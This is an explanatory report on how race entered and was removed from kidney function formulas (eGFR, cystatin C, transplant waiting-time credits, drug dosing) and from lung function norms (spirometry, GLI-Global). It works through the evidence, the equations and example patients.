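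The first of the two formulas that made race a standard input came from a 1999 study of diet in 1,628 people with kidney disease, according to *Glomerular Filtration Rate Assessment in Children*. The study was called Modification of Diet in Renal Disease, or MDRD. Its short formula, in the version that laboratories adopted from 2005, is:

eGFR = 175 × creatinine^(−1.154) × age^(−0.203) × 0.742 (if female) × 1.210 (if Black)

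The MDRD formula was less accurate in people without kidney disease. In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a replacement that used the same four inputs. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies* reports that the group developed the new formula using data from 8,254 people in ten studies and tested it on 3,896 people from 16 others.

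The developers regressed the logarithm of measured filtration on creatinine, age, sex and race. Undoing the logarithm turns each term into a multiplier. The multiplier for Black participants was 1.159 (95% interval 1.144 to 1.170), so their measured filtration was about 16% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex.

In 2021 the group fitted the same regression to the same data without race. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, give both formulas, with creatinine in mg/dL:

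2009: eGFR = 141 × min(creatinine/κ, 1)^α × max(creatinine/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

2021: eGFR = 142 × min(creatinine/κ, 1)^α × max(creatinine/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

| | κ, both formulas | α, 2009 | α, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.7 | −0.329 | −0.241 |
| Men | 0.9 | −0.411 | −0.302 |

Min and max mean the smaller and the larger of the two values in brackets. When creatinine is above κ, the min factor equals 1 and has no effect. Below κ, the same is true of the max factor. The multiplier for women raises their result, but their lower κ reduces it by more. At any creatinine above 0.9, both formulas give a woman an eGFR about 25% lower than a man's at the same age.

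### The muscle explanation

The evidence that greater muscle mass explains Black patients' higher creatinine is weak. Physician's Weekly quotes the kidney specialist Akinlolu Ojo, who called this explanation "a blatantly racist inference".

Hsu, Yang and Parikh (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, tested whether extra muscle explains why including race makes creatinine-based estimates of kidney function more accurate. They studied 1,248 adults with kidney disease, 37% of them Black. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the estimates became less accurate when the researchers left out race, and also when they left out genetic ancestry. The researchers then adjusted for influences on creatinine other than filtration, including measures related to muscle. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that the error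 remained. If extra muscle had been the whole explanation, the adjustment should have removed most of the error.

The race term also varies between data sets. It was 1.210 in the MDRD formula and 1.159 in the 2009 formula. Inker and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Flamant and colleagues that supported a smaller factor for African Europeans than for African Americans, which is hard to explain if the term reflects a trait that all Black people share.

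Part of the race coefficient may come from how the developers recruited participants. In the data behind the 2009 formula, 17% of non-Black participants but 3% of Black participants were prospective kidney donors, who are usually very healthy. Diabetes was more common among non-Black participants (37% versus 11%), and obesity was more common among Black participants (47% versus 24%). The regression adjusted only for creatinine, age and sex, so the race coefficient could include some effects of these differences.

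The difference in creatinine appeared in the original data, in the patients Hsu and colleagues studied, and in the newer data Inker and colleagues used to test the formulas, but its cause is still unknown.

### One patient under each formula

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL, four times his κ of 0.9, the 2009 formula gives 141 × 4^(−1.209) × 0.9929^50 = 141 × 0.187 × 0.700, or 18.5. If he is recorded as Black, multiplying by 1.159 raises this to 21.4. (Calculators that round the age factor to 0.993 give 18.6 and 21.5.) The 2021 formula gives 142 × 0.189 × 0.733, or 19.7.

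| Formula | Not recorded as Black | Recorded as Black | Creatinine at which eGFR reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD | 18.0 | 21.8 | not calculated |
| 2009 CKD-EPI | 18.5 | 21.4 | 3.37 if not Black, 3.81 if Black |
| 2021 CKD-EPI | 19.7 | 19.7 | 3.56 for everyone |

In the United States, a patient starts accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant at an eGFR of 20 or below. Under the 2009 formula, this man qualifies if a clerk recorded him as white but not if the clerk recorded him as Black. Under the 2021 formula, he qualifies either way.

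The new formula raises the creatinine level at which non-Black patients qualify, the opposite of its effect for Black patients. A 50-year-old white man used to qualify at 3.37 mg/dL and now qualifies at 3.56 mg/dL.

### The choices in 2021

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to decide what to do about race in kidney formulas. Over ten months it narrowed 26 approaches to five. The main choices were to drop the race coefficient and keep the rest of the 2009 formula, to refit the formula without race, or to add a second blood marker, cystatin C.

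Inker and colleagues tested these choices on 4,050 people from 12 studies that the developers had not used to build the formulas. All had their filtration measured directly, and 579 were Black. The table gives the median error for each group and the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value.

| Formula | Median error, Black | Median error, non-Black | Difference between groups | Within 30%, Black / non-Black |
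|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 | 85% / 90% |
| 2009 creatinine, coefficient dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 | 86% / 90% |
| 2021 creatinine, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 | 87% / 87% |
| Cystatin C alone | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 | 85% / 89% |
| Both markers, with race | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 | 89% / 92% |
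| Both markers, refitted without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 | 91% / 91% |

The old formula did overestimate Black patients' kidney function, as its critics said. But without the race coefficient, which several hospitals had already dropped, the formula underestimated it by about twice as much. A rough interpolation between the two results suggests that a smaller coefficient, about 1.11, would have made the errors equal in these data. A formula that uses only creatinine loses accuracy without a race term.

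Refitting the formula doesn't solve this problem. A race-free formula has to give the same estimate to a Black patient and a white patient with the same creatinine, age and sex. If true filtration differs on average between Black and white patients who match on those three inputs, the estimate must be wrong on average for at least one group, and the developers can only choose how to divide the error.

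Inker and colleagues reweighted the development data so that the share of Black participants ranged from 0% to 100%. This changed each group's error but not the difference between the two groups' errors. Black people made up 31.5% of the original development data, compared with about 13% of American adults. If the data had matched the population, the refitted formula would have been more accurate for non-Black patients and less accurate for Black patients.

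When the researchers adjusted for differences in how the studies measured filtration, the old formula's error for Black participants disappeared, and the formula underestimated filtration in everyone else. The difference in error between the groups stayed the same. The data are therefore better evidence of that difference than of which group the old formula misjudged.

Most of the people in the test also had fairly healthy kidneys. Only 140 of the 579 Black participants were women, and only 14 had a measured filtration below 30, so the test provides almost no direct evidence on Black patients near the transplant threshold of 20. The development data are more helpful because they included 513 Black participants below 30.

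For an individual patient, the formula's ordinary imprecision is larger than the effect of the race term. About one estimate in eight was off by more than 30%. If a patient's true filtration is 20, a 30% error gives an estimate of 14 or 26. The race term still matters because it shifted every Black patient's result in the same direction.

The task force recommended that all American laboratories adopt the refitted creatinine formula immediately. Every laboratory could already measure creatinine, and the task force judged that the consequences would not fall disproportionately on any one group. It also called for much wider use of cystatin C, especially to confirm the result in people with or at risk of kidney disease. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, says that the recommendation was based mainly on the study by Inker and colleagues. Four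 of that study's authors, including Inker, sat on the task force, so its endorsement is not independent of the study.

### Adding cystatin C

Cells throughout the body release cystatin C, a small protein that the kidneys filter out and break down. Its level depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does. The 2021 formula that uses both markers, with cystatin C in mg/L, is:

eGFR = 135 × min(creatinine/κ, 1)^α × max(creatinine/κ, 1)^(−0.544) × min(cystatin C/0.8, 1)^(−0.323) × max(cystatin C/0.8, 1)^(−0.778) × 0.9961^age × 0.963 (if female)

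κ is unchanged, and α is −0.219 for women and −0.144 for men. For the man with a creatinine of 3.6, a cystatin C of 2.4 gives an eGFR of 22.2, and a cystatin C of 3.2 gives 17.8. The cystatin C result can therefore determine whether he starts to accrue waiting time, and the equation does not use his race.

In the test by Inker and colleagues, the formula using both creatinine and cystatin C was almost unbiased for Black participants and put 68% of them in the correct stage of kidney disease, compared with 62% for the 2021 creatinine formula and 63% for the old formula with race. The formula using cystatin C alone had the smallest difference between the groups, but its estimates were more scattered than those of the formula using both markers.

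More recent evidence suggests that measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine is useful for patients of any race. *Discordance in Creatinine- and Cystatin C-Based eGFR and Clinical Outcomes* (Estrella, Ballew and colleagues, November 2025) pooled studies to see what happens to people whose two estimates disagree. HealthDay reports that the cystatin C estimate was more than 30% below the creatinine estimate in 11% of outpatients and 35% of hospital inpatients. Over an average of 11 years, outpatients with such a difference had a 69% higher death rate and a 29% higher rate of kidney failure than those whose estimates roughly agreed.

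These results don't prove that the lower estimate is right. Inflammation, obesity and steroid treatment all raise cystatin C, and illness that wastes muscle lowers creatinine. Each could make the two estimates disagree in a sick person whose kidneys had not changed. But a reassuring creatinine result isn't enough reason to stop investigating when the cystatin C result is poor.

### Does the race-free formula hide risk?

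Some researchers object that the race-free creatinine formula removes an existing inequality from the statistics. Black Americans are about three times as likely as white Americans to progress to kidney failure, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care*. *Association of Estimated GFR Calculated Using Race-Free Equations With Kidney Failure* (JAMA, 2022) examined whether this difference remains among people with the same eGFR. It covered 62,011 people, a third of them Black, from eight American cohorts, with an average follow-up of 13 years.

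The second column of the table compares how often Black and non-Black participants with an eGFR of 60 went on to need dialysis or a transplant.

| Formula | Rate of kidney failure, Black relative to non-Black, at an eGFR of 60 | Share with an eGFR below 60, Black / non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | 2.8 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.9) | 11% / 12% |
| Creatinine, without race | 1.3 (0.8 to 2.1) | 15% / 9% |
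| Cystatin C alone | 3.0 (1.5 to 5.8) | 17% / 18% |
| Both markers, without race | 2.8 (1.4 to 5.4) | 13% / 11% |

The race-free creatinine formula is the exception because it underestimates kidney function in Black people and overestimates it in others. At an estimate of 60, true kidney function is typically somewhat above 60 in Black people and somewhat below 60 in non-Black people, so comparing the two groups at the same estimate makes their risks look similar. The study concluded that the formula with both markers may be preferable for assessing racial differences in risk.

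With the race-free creatinine formula, the same eGFR now indicates a more similar risk of kidney failure in both groups, but only because two measurement errors offset a real difference in risk. The formula could therefore seem better if judged by calibration. Researchers need an accurate measure of kidney function to find out whether Black patients get worse care at the same level of function.

On average, the formula doesn't make a Black patient's kidneys look healthier than they are. Doctors are more likely to miss kidney disease in a non-Black patient whose true filtration is below 60 but whose estimate is above it. The American Society of Nephrology (2021) summarised a study that found removing the race adjustment would not make predictions of kidney failure less accurate.

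### British and European choices

In August 2021 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes treatment guidelines for England, dropped the ethnicity adjustment from its kidney guideline and kept the 2009 formula without refitting it. *CYSTATIN C* reports that the European federation of clinical laboratories also supports using the 2009 formula without the coefficient for Black patients. The federation's reasons are that Black people make up a smaller share of European populations and that the 2009 formula is more accurate than the 2021 one for everyone else. It also recommends using cystatin C more often.

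This option has the largest error for Black participants in the American data. It may be less harmful in Europe if, as Flamant and colleagues concluded, African Europeans need a smaller correction. Even so, any remaining error affects only Black patients, because the formula is fitted to everyone else.

*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the formulas in 21,617 Amsterdam adults from six ethnic groups. The 2021 formula gave lower estimates of kidney function than the 2009 formula with race for African Surinamese and Ghanaian participants, and slightly higher estimates for the other groups. Few people changed category, and estimates of heart disease risk were virtually identical. The participants were aged 18 to 70 and most had healthy kidneys, so a small shift rarely moved anyone across a threshold. The study compared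 the formulas only with each other, so it doesn't show which of them was closest to true filtration.

The European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC) has also developed a race-free formula. According to *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity*, the consortium recruited its Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo, whereas those in the CKD-EPI data were African Americans. Delanaye (2024) tested the European formula in Americans and attributes the 2021 formula's opposite errors in Black and non-Black people to its design.

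Choosing between the two race-free formulas changes how much kidney disease a country appears to have. *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* applied three formulas to an American survey from 2017 and 2018. Under the 2009 formula, which includes race, 6.8% of Black and 8.5% of white adults had a low eGFR. The 2021 formula raised the Black figure to 9.7% and lowered the white figure to 6.4%, while the European formula raised both, to 11.3% and 9.0%.

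### Who gains or loses a diagnosis

Diao, Wu and colleagues (2022) estimated how the 2021 creatinine formula would change recommended care if every American doctor used it. They applied the old and new formulas to 44,360 people who took part in national health surveys between 2001 and 2018.

| Recommended care | Black adults | Non-Black adults |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of chronic kidney disease | 434,000 gain one | 5.51 million lose one |
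| Stage of disease | 584,000 move to a more advanced stage | 4.59 million move to a less advanced stage |
| Referral to a kidney specialist | 41,800 gain one | 75,800 lose one |
| Eligibility to donate a kidney | 246,000 lose it | 3.96 million gain it |
| Drug doses | 222,000 need a lower dose | 1.47 million no longer need a lower dose |

The 95% interval for new diagnoses in Black adults runs from 350,000 to 517,000. Inker and colleagues applied the same change of formula to older surveys and projected about 620,000 more Black adults with kidney disease and 3.2 million fewer non-Black adults. The two projections have the same direction for each group but differ in size.

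Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing* explains that an earlier diagnosis can bring Black patients earlier specialist care, transplant evaluation and insurance coverage. Inker and colleagues warn that it can also lead to overdiagnosis and the loss of treatments that doctors avoid when filtration is low. For non-Black patients, the new formula could leave some disease undiagnosed. The old formula was nearly unbiased for them in the test data, so some of the 5.5 million who would lose a diagnosis probably do have reduced kidney function.

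These figures count survey participants whose results would cross a threshold, which may not change their care. Stanford's hospitals switched to the new formula on 1 December 2021. Stanford Health Policy reports that researchers followed more than 547,000 adults who had a creatinine test between January 2019 and September 2023 and found no change in referrals or visits to kidney specialists, among Black patients or anyone else. The researchers point out that doctors don't base decisions on eGFR alone, and that income, insurance and access to care probably do more to cause inequities.

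The result also roughly matches the projections. The 41,800 additional referrals amount to about one in 760 Black adults in the country, too few to notice in one health system's referral rate. The Stanford study is therefore good evidence that the new formula didn't greatly change specialist care, but it can't show whether the few patients near the referral threshold benefited.

### Drug doses

The kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so a patient with weak kidneys needs smaller doses of those drugs. Overestimating kidney function can lead to a toxic dose, and underestimating it can lead to an ineffective one. The American Society of Nephrology warned in a 2021 summary that removing race from the estimate could bring major changes in prescribing for Black patients.

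Until recently, however, pharmacists mostly used a formula that never included race. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate* gives this formula, which Cockcroft and Gault published in the 1970s:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine) × 0.85 (if female)

In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) published a consensus statement in which five American pharmacy organisations supported replacing the Cockcroft-Gault formula with the 2021 creatinine formula for adults. The developers of the Cockcroft-Gault formula used data from 249 white men and only estimated the 15% reduction for women. They also tested it against creatinine clearance, which overestimates true filtration. Pharmacists disagree about which body weight to enter. When an older patient's creatinine is below the normal range, some enter a higher value than the one measured, although the evidence is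 against doing so.

By 2011 most laboratories had also adopted a standard method for measuring creatinine that lowered the average result by 12%. Because the Cockcroft-Gault formula divides by creatinine, its estimate for the same level of kidney function is now about 14% higher than when manufacturers ran the studies behind many dosing instructions.

Suppose the man with a creatinine of 3.6 weighs 80 kg and is 178 cm tall, and a drug's label calls for a lower dose below 25 mL/min. An older laboratory test would have measured his creatinine at about 4.1. The Cockcroft-Gault formula would then have given a clearance of 24.4, and he would have received the lower dose. With today's test, the formula gives 27.8, so he gets the full dose.

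The 2021 formula gives him 19.7 mL/min for a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres, but the amount of drug he clears depends on his actual size. The consensus statement therefore recommends that pharmacists adjust for body surface. His body surface is about 1.99 square metres, so his filtration is 19.7 × 1.99 ÷ 1.73, or 22.7 mL/min, and he gets the lower dose again. Without this adjustment, pharmacists would underdose large patients and overdose small ones.

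The statement cites data showing that the adjusted formula predicts the clearance of the antibiotics vancomycin, cefepime, meropenem and aminoglycosides better than Cockcroft-Gault. The data support the change for those drugs, but they don't show that patients recover more often or have fewer side effects. Since 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration has recommended that manufacturers use eGFR in their kidney studies, so newer labels will increasingly match the new formula. The statement allows exceptions for ongoing clinical trials of drugs with a narrow margin between an effective and a toxic dose, if the trial's protocol requires another method.

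Older drug labels will remain a problem for years because their cut-offs assume the Cockcroft-Gault formula. The University of Minnesota's *Shifting Paradigms in Kidney Function Assessment for Medication Dosing* (2026) advises pharmacists to use clinical judgement when the two methods recommend different doses, and to measure the drug's level in the blood when necessary.

The race-free creatinine formula also tends to underestimate filtration in Black patients, so some of the 222,000 Black adults in the projection would get less of a drug than they need. Using both creatinine and cystatin C would reduce this risk. The pharmacy organisations endorsed the 2021 formula as the best one based on creatinine alone, which is not a reason to prefer it when a cystatin C result is available.

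### Giving back waiting time

Waiting time is a major factor in who gets a donated kidney. In UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds*, a kidney specialist explains that patients can start to accrue waiting time before dialysis, and that those who avoid dialysis or have it only briefly generally do better. The race coefficient delayed when Black patients started to accrue waiting time.

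The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, prohibited race-based eGFR formulas from 27 July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that this did not help Black patients already on the list, whose starting dates still reflected the old formula. The network's board therefore approved a second policy in December 2022. *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, from UNOS, which administered the network at the time, gives its effective date as 5 January 2023. Two later press releases, Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* and Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, wrongly date the second policy to December 2023.

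Transplant programmes had until 3 January 2024 to review their Black candidates, find those who would have qualified sooner under a race-neutral formula, and apply to have their waiting time backdated. They can still apply for candidates they missed.

How much waiting time a patient regains depends on how quickly their kidneys failed and which formula the programme uses. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) note in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* that the 2022 rule allows any formula without a race variable. For a 50-year-old Black man with an eGFR of 20 under the 2009 formula with race, the 2021 formula would have given 18.4, and the 2009 formula without the race coefficient 17.3. If he was losing one unit a year, he would regain about 1.6 years under the 2021 formula and 2.7 years under the 2009 formula without the coefficient. If he was losing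 four units a year, he would regain about five months under the 2021 formula.

In March 2026, Khazanchi and colleagues published a national evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of 181,314 adults on the active kidney transplant waiting list, 56,344 (31.1%) of whom were Black. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates received waiting-time credit, with a median of 1.7 years. The middle half received between 0.9 and 3.0 years, and the largest credit was 21.2 years. Together, the candidates regained 51,061 years of waiting time.

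In a simple comparison of transplant rates before and after the policy, a national trend could look like an effect of the credits, so the researchers used an interrupted time series. This method fits one trend to the rate before the policy and another to the rate after it, then estimates whether the rate jumped when the policy began and whether the slope changed. They ran the same analysis on all other candidates, who faced the same national conditions but received no credit. The data covered January 2022 to June 2025.

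| | Black candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Change when the policy began, transplants per 1,000 listings | 5.3 more (95% interval 3.5 to 7.0) | No significant change (−1.8 to 0.7) |
| Trend afterwards, per month | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.05) |

There is strong evidence that the credits caused the jump in the transplant rate for Black candidates. The rate jumped only for them, so a general rise in transplants can't explain it. Afterwards the rate fell equally fast in both groups, which suggests that a national trend caused the decline and that the credits did not wear off. The increase also appeared only in transplants from deceased donors, where waiting time helps decide who gets a kidney. Waiting time has no role when a relative or friend donates one, and living-donor transplants did not change significantly.

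The study had only a year of data from before the policy, which is short for estimating a trend. The 2022 ban on race-based formulas took effect in the middle of that year and also affected Black candidates in particular, so comparing them with other candidates can't fully separate the ban's effects from those of the credits. Programmes also submitted the credits gradually, while the model assumes a jump at the start.

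Because donated kidneys are scarce, other candidates may have received fewer transplants. If every additional transplant for Black candidates had meant one fewer for the others, the others' rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000, given the sizes of the two groups. That is outside the interval in the table, so the others probably did not lose that many. They may still have lost some, since the interval includes a fall of up to 1.8 per 1,000.

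Many Black candidates received no credit. According to CU Anschutz, 32% of Black candidates' listings had received a modification after about a year. Some of the rest had nothing to regain, for example because they were listed after the ban. Others had a claim but could not document it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed up 274 Black patients at one transplant centre who were eligible for a modification. Only 109 (40%) received one, while 104 (38%) lacked the necessary laboratory records. Another 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. Patients who got no time back were more likely to have only recent blood results from dialysis. The credit is therefore hardest to get for people who saw a doctor late, because nobody was testing their blood when their kidney function first crossed the threshold.

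## Replacing race-specific norms for lung function

Kidney researchers could test each new formula against directly measured filtration, but lung specialists can't measure what an ill patient's lung function would be if the patient were healthy. They have to build norms from healthy people, and for decades they chose those people partly by race.

### Reading a breathing test

In spirometry, the patient takes a deep breath and blows it out as hard as possible into a machine, which records FEV1 and the forced vital capacity (FVC), the total volume exhaled. Asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) narrow the airways, which lowers FEV1 more than FVC and so reduces the ratio of FEV1 to FVC. If the volumes are low but the ratio is normal, the lungs may be stiff, the breathing muscles may be weak, or the person may just have small lungs. According to *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary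 Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023), the ratio varies little between racial groups, so the dispute about race is mainly about the volumes.

The predicted value is the norm's average for the patient's age, sex and height. Software can report the patient's result as a percentage of the predicted value, with 80% as a common cut-off, or as a z-score, the number of standard deviations the result is above or below the predicted value. The lower limit of normal is the fifth percentile of the healthy group, a z-score of about −1.64.

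Bhakta and colleagues give the example of a six-foot-tall, 40-year-old man with an FEV1 of 3.50 L. The z-scores in the table are approximate.

| | White norm | Black norm |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted FEV1 | 4.50 L | 3.84 L |
| Lower limit of normal | 3.56 L | 2.95 L |
| Percent of predicted | 78% | 91% |
| z-score | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Result | Abnormal | Normal |

The lower limit of normal is a statistical convention. By definition, 5% of healthy people fall below it, and someone born with large lungs can lose a lot of function before reaching it. By contrast, doctors set the cut-off for high blood pressure based partly on trials showing who benefits from treatment.

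### Where the correction factor came from

In the 1840s John Hutchinson, a British physician who worked for a life insurance company, tested 2,130 people and grouped them by occupation, among other things. Samuel Cartwright, a proslavery physician in the American South, built a spirometer but grouped people by race. He reported a 20% "deficiency" in the lungs of Black people, and defenders of slavery cited such claims to justify slavery. After the Civil War, a study of Union soldiers found that lung capacity was 4% to 12% lower in Black soldiers. It did not mention that formerly enslaved men had eaten worse, lived in more crowded camps and had more tuberculosis. When an insurance statistician cited the soldiers' results in 1896 as proof of racial inferiority, the Black scholar Kelly Miller replied that living conditions had damaged Black people's lungs.

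The modern correction factor comes from a 1974 study by Charles Rossiter and Hans Weill of 244 men in Louisiana who had worked with asbestos but had no symptoms. White men's lung volumes were 1.132 times those of Black men of the same age and height. Rossiter and Weill argued that social causes were probably unimportant because the men lived and worked in similar conditions. This reasoning is weak because men who share a workplace may have had very different childhoods, and premature birth, a mother's smoking, early infections and polluted air can all limit lung growth in childhood.

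Suppose the white norm for a patient is 4.00 L and he blows out 3.00 L, which is 75% of predicted. If a clerk records him as Black, his norm falls to 3.53 L (4.00 divided by 1.132), and the same 3.00 L is 85% of predicted. With a cut-off of 80%, his result is abnormal by the white norm but normal by the Black norm.

Published accounts differ on how the 1.132 factor is applied. Adibi and Sadatsafavi write that the white norm is multiplied by it, but that would raise this patient's norm to 4.53 L and put him at 66%, making Black patients look sicker. Bhakta and colleagues describe a correction to Black people's measurements. Multiplying his 3.00 L by 1.132 gives 3.40 L, or 85% of the white norm, the same result as dividing the norm by 1.132. Only an adjustment in this direction fits Rossiter and Weill's view that the racial difference in lung function is harmless.

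In the early 1970s, about 20% of American cotton workers had byssinosis, a lung disease caused by cotton dust, according to the CDC. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) introduced a cotton dust standard that required breathing tests and, in effect, set national rules for spirometry. OSHA lowered the norms for Black workers by 15% to avoid "inadvertently fostering discrimination in hiring practices", although it acknowledged other data that suggested a difference of 8%. A larger adjustment excludes fewer Black applicants from jobs, but it also lets a Black worker lose more lung function before the test shows a problem.

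Doctors were slower to adjust for race. In a 1990 survey of 181 American and Canadian laboratories, 53% made no adjustment, and most of the rest used a factor between 1.10 and 1.15. In 2005 the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society, the main professional bodies for lung specialists, began recommending race-specific norms.

### From four norms to one

In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international network of researchers, published norms based on about 74,000 healthy people from many countries. The norms, called GLI-2012, had separate versions for white people (57,395 participants), African Americans (3,545), Northeast Asians (4,992) and Southeast Asians (8,255). A fifth version, "Other", averaged these four and was meant for everyone else. Bhakta and colleagues warn that the African American version probably doesn't suit Black people from Africa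 or elsewhere.

The network's race-averaged norm, GLI-Global, followed in 2022. It uses the same data but weights participants so that each of the four groups counts equally. White participants outnumbered African Americans by 16 to one, so each African American's result counts about 16 times as much as each white participant's. Two of the four groups are Asian, so Asian participants carry half the total weight, even when the norm is used for a Black American. Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that no evidence supports equal weights, while the GLI researchers say the weights make little difference.

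*A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023), which introduced GLI-Global, also tested the old explanation that lung function differs by race because Black people have shorter trunks, and so smaller chests, for their height. In data on 6,984 Americans, adding sitting height made the norms slightly more precise but did not explain the differences between racial groups. Other studies have found otherwise, including one in which sitting height explained up to 40% of the remaining variation. Even a clear link would be hard to interpret, because deprivation in childhood can affect body proportions as well as lungs.

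GLI-Global also has a wider normal range than the "Other" norm, though its average predictions are similar, so its lower limit is further below the predicted value. A patient can be under 80% of predicted but still above the lower limit of normal, so the choice of cut-off can matter as much as the choice of norm.

The American Thoracic Society's 2021 workshop on race ended without agreement. Five new studies then persuaded most participants, and 30 of the 33 supported a single averaged norm, GLI-Global. One dissenter wanted patients compared with people of the same race and believed body proportions are partly inherited. Another accepted a norm without a race input but objected to using race to build it. The third feared a loss of precision. The society published its recommendation in 2023, and the European Respiratory Society endorsed it. Bhakta and colleagues acknowledge that GLI-Global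 is a composite of racial groups and can still make the effects of harmful exposures look normal, because the healthy volunteers used to build it had those exposures too.

American lung specialists appear to support the change. *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 66 of them. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that 64% preferred race-averaged norms and 9% recommended race-specific ones. Only 29% of those invited replied, and nearly all worked in academic hospitals, so views in ordinary clinics may differ. In the 43-country public survey, by contrast, 40% preferred race-specific norms and 28% preferred race-averaged ones.

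### Millions of changed results

In 2024 Diao and colleagues projected the effects of the new lung function norms, as they had earlier done for the new kidney formula. They calculated results under GLI-2012 and GLI-Global for 369,077 people in two national American health surveys, UK Biobank, a heart disease study and the American lung transplant registry. They then used the more recent of the two national surveys to estimate the changes among the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who can complete a reliable test.

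About 12.5 million people would move into or out of an abnormal category. In the table, "non-obstructive" means that at least one volume is low but the ratio is normal.

| Outcome under GLI-Global | Black Americans | White Americans | All whose category changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-obstructive abnormal result | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer | 9.62 million |
| Moderate or severe COPD | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer | 1.66 million |
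| Lungs disqualify them from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer | 2.28 million |
| Moderate or severe impairment rating | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer | 1.58 million |
| Veterans' disability pay per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less | 413,000 veterans |

Non-obstructive results would become 141% more common among Black people (95% interval 113% to 169%) and 69% less common among white people (63% to 74%). Hispanic people would have 1.37 million fewer non-obstructive results, because GLI-2012 had used the white norm for them. COPD grades would change for about 2.05 million people, and three-quarters of them would get a milder grade.

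These figures count people whose category would change, and many of them would notice no difference. The firefighting and impairment projections cover adults exposed to dust or fumes at work, most of whom will never apply to a fire department. Laboratories also combine spirometry with scans and other tests before diagnosing disease. The changes in disability payments are large for the people affected. About 216,000 Black veterans would gain money, most of them between $1,991 and $4,110 a year and a few $27,600, while 150,000 white veterans would lose $1,991 or $4,110 a year.

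The researchers also recalculated the order of the 1,399 people on the 2020 American lung transplant list. Black and Asian candidates would have moved up 21 places on average and waited 4.3 fewer days. White and Hispanic candidates would have moved down about four places and waited 1.1 days longer. The largest gain was 150 places, or 4.6 weeks, for a 72-year-old Black woman. The allocation score has not used spirometry since 2021, so this effect no longer occurs, but doctors still use percent of predicted when deciding whom to refer for a transplant.

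The study then tested how well each norm's z-scores predicted 11 outcomes, including breathlessness, hospital stays, new asthma and COPD, and death. Concordance differed between the norms by no more than 0.011 for any outcome, and for death from any cause within ten years it was 0.620 with both.

Like AUROC, concordance does not depend on a single cut-off, so it can stay almost the same while millions of people change category. With the lower limit of normal as the cut-off, GLI-Global raised both sensitivity and the false positive rate for most outcomes among Black participants, and lowered both among white and Hispanic participants. Diao and colleagues could not tell how many of the new abnormal results reflected undetected disease and how many were false alarms.

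### A norm's hidden assumption

Race-specific norms imply that none of the gap between Black and white people's lungs comes from harmful conditions. Using the white norm for everyone implies that all of it does. An averaged norm falls somewhere between, so it also implies a share, which Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated as follows:

implied share = (averaged norm − Black norm) ÷ (white norm − Black norm)

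A study of survey data on 9,878 American adults, 2,089 of them Black, found that GLI-Global works as if social and environmental exposure caused 62% of the Black–white gap in FEV1 and 39% of the Asian–white gap. These percentages result from giving the four groups equal weight; nobody chose them. The same researchers had earlier estimated from survey data that such exposure explains 26.3% of the Black–white gap and 6.6% of the Asian–white gap.

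The difference can change a patient's result. The table applies each share to the man who blew out 3.00 L, using the 1974 factor as the size of the gap.

| Share of the gap due to exposure | Norm | Patient's percent of predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None (Black norm) | 3.53 L | 85% |
| 26% (survey estimate) | 3.66 L | 82% |
| 62% (GLI-Global) | 3.82 L | 78% |
| All (white norm) | 4.00 L | 75% |

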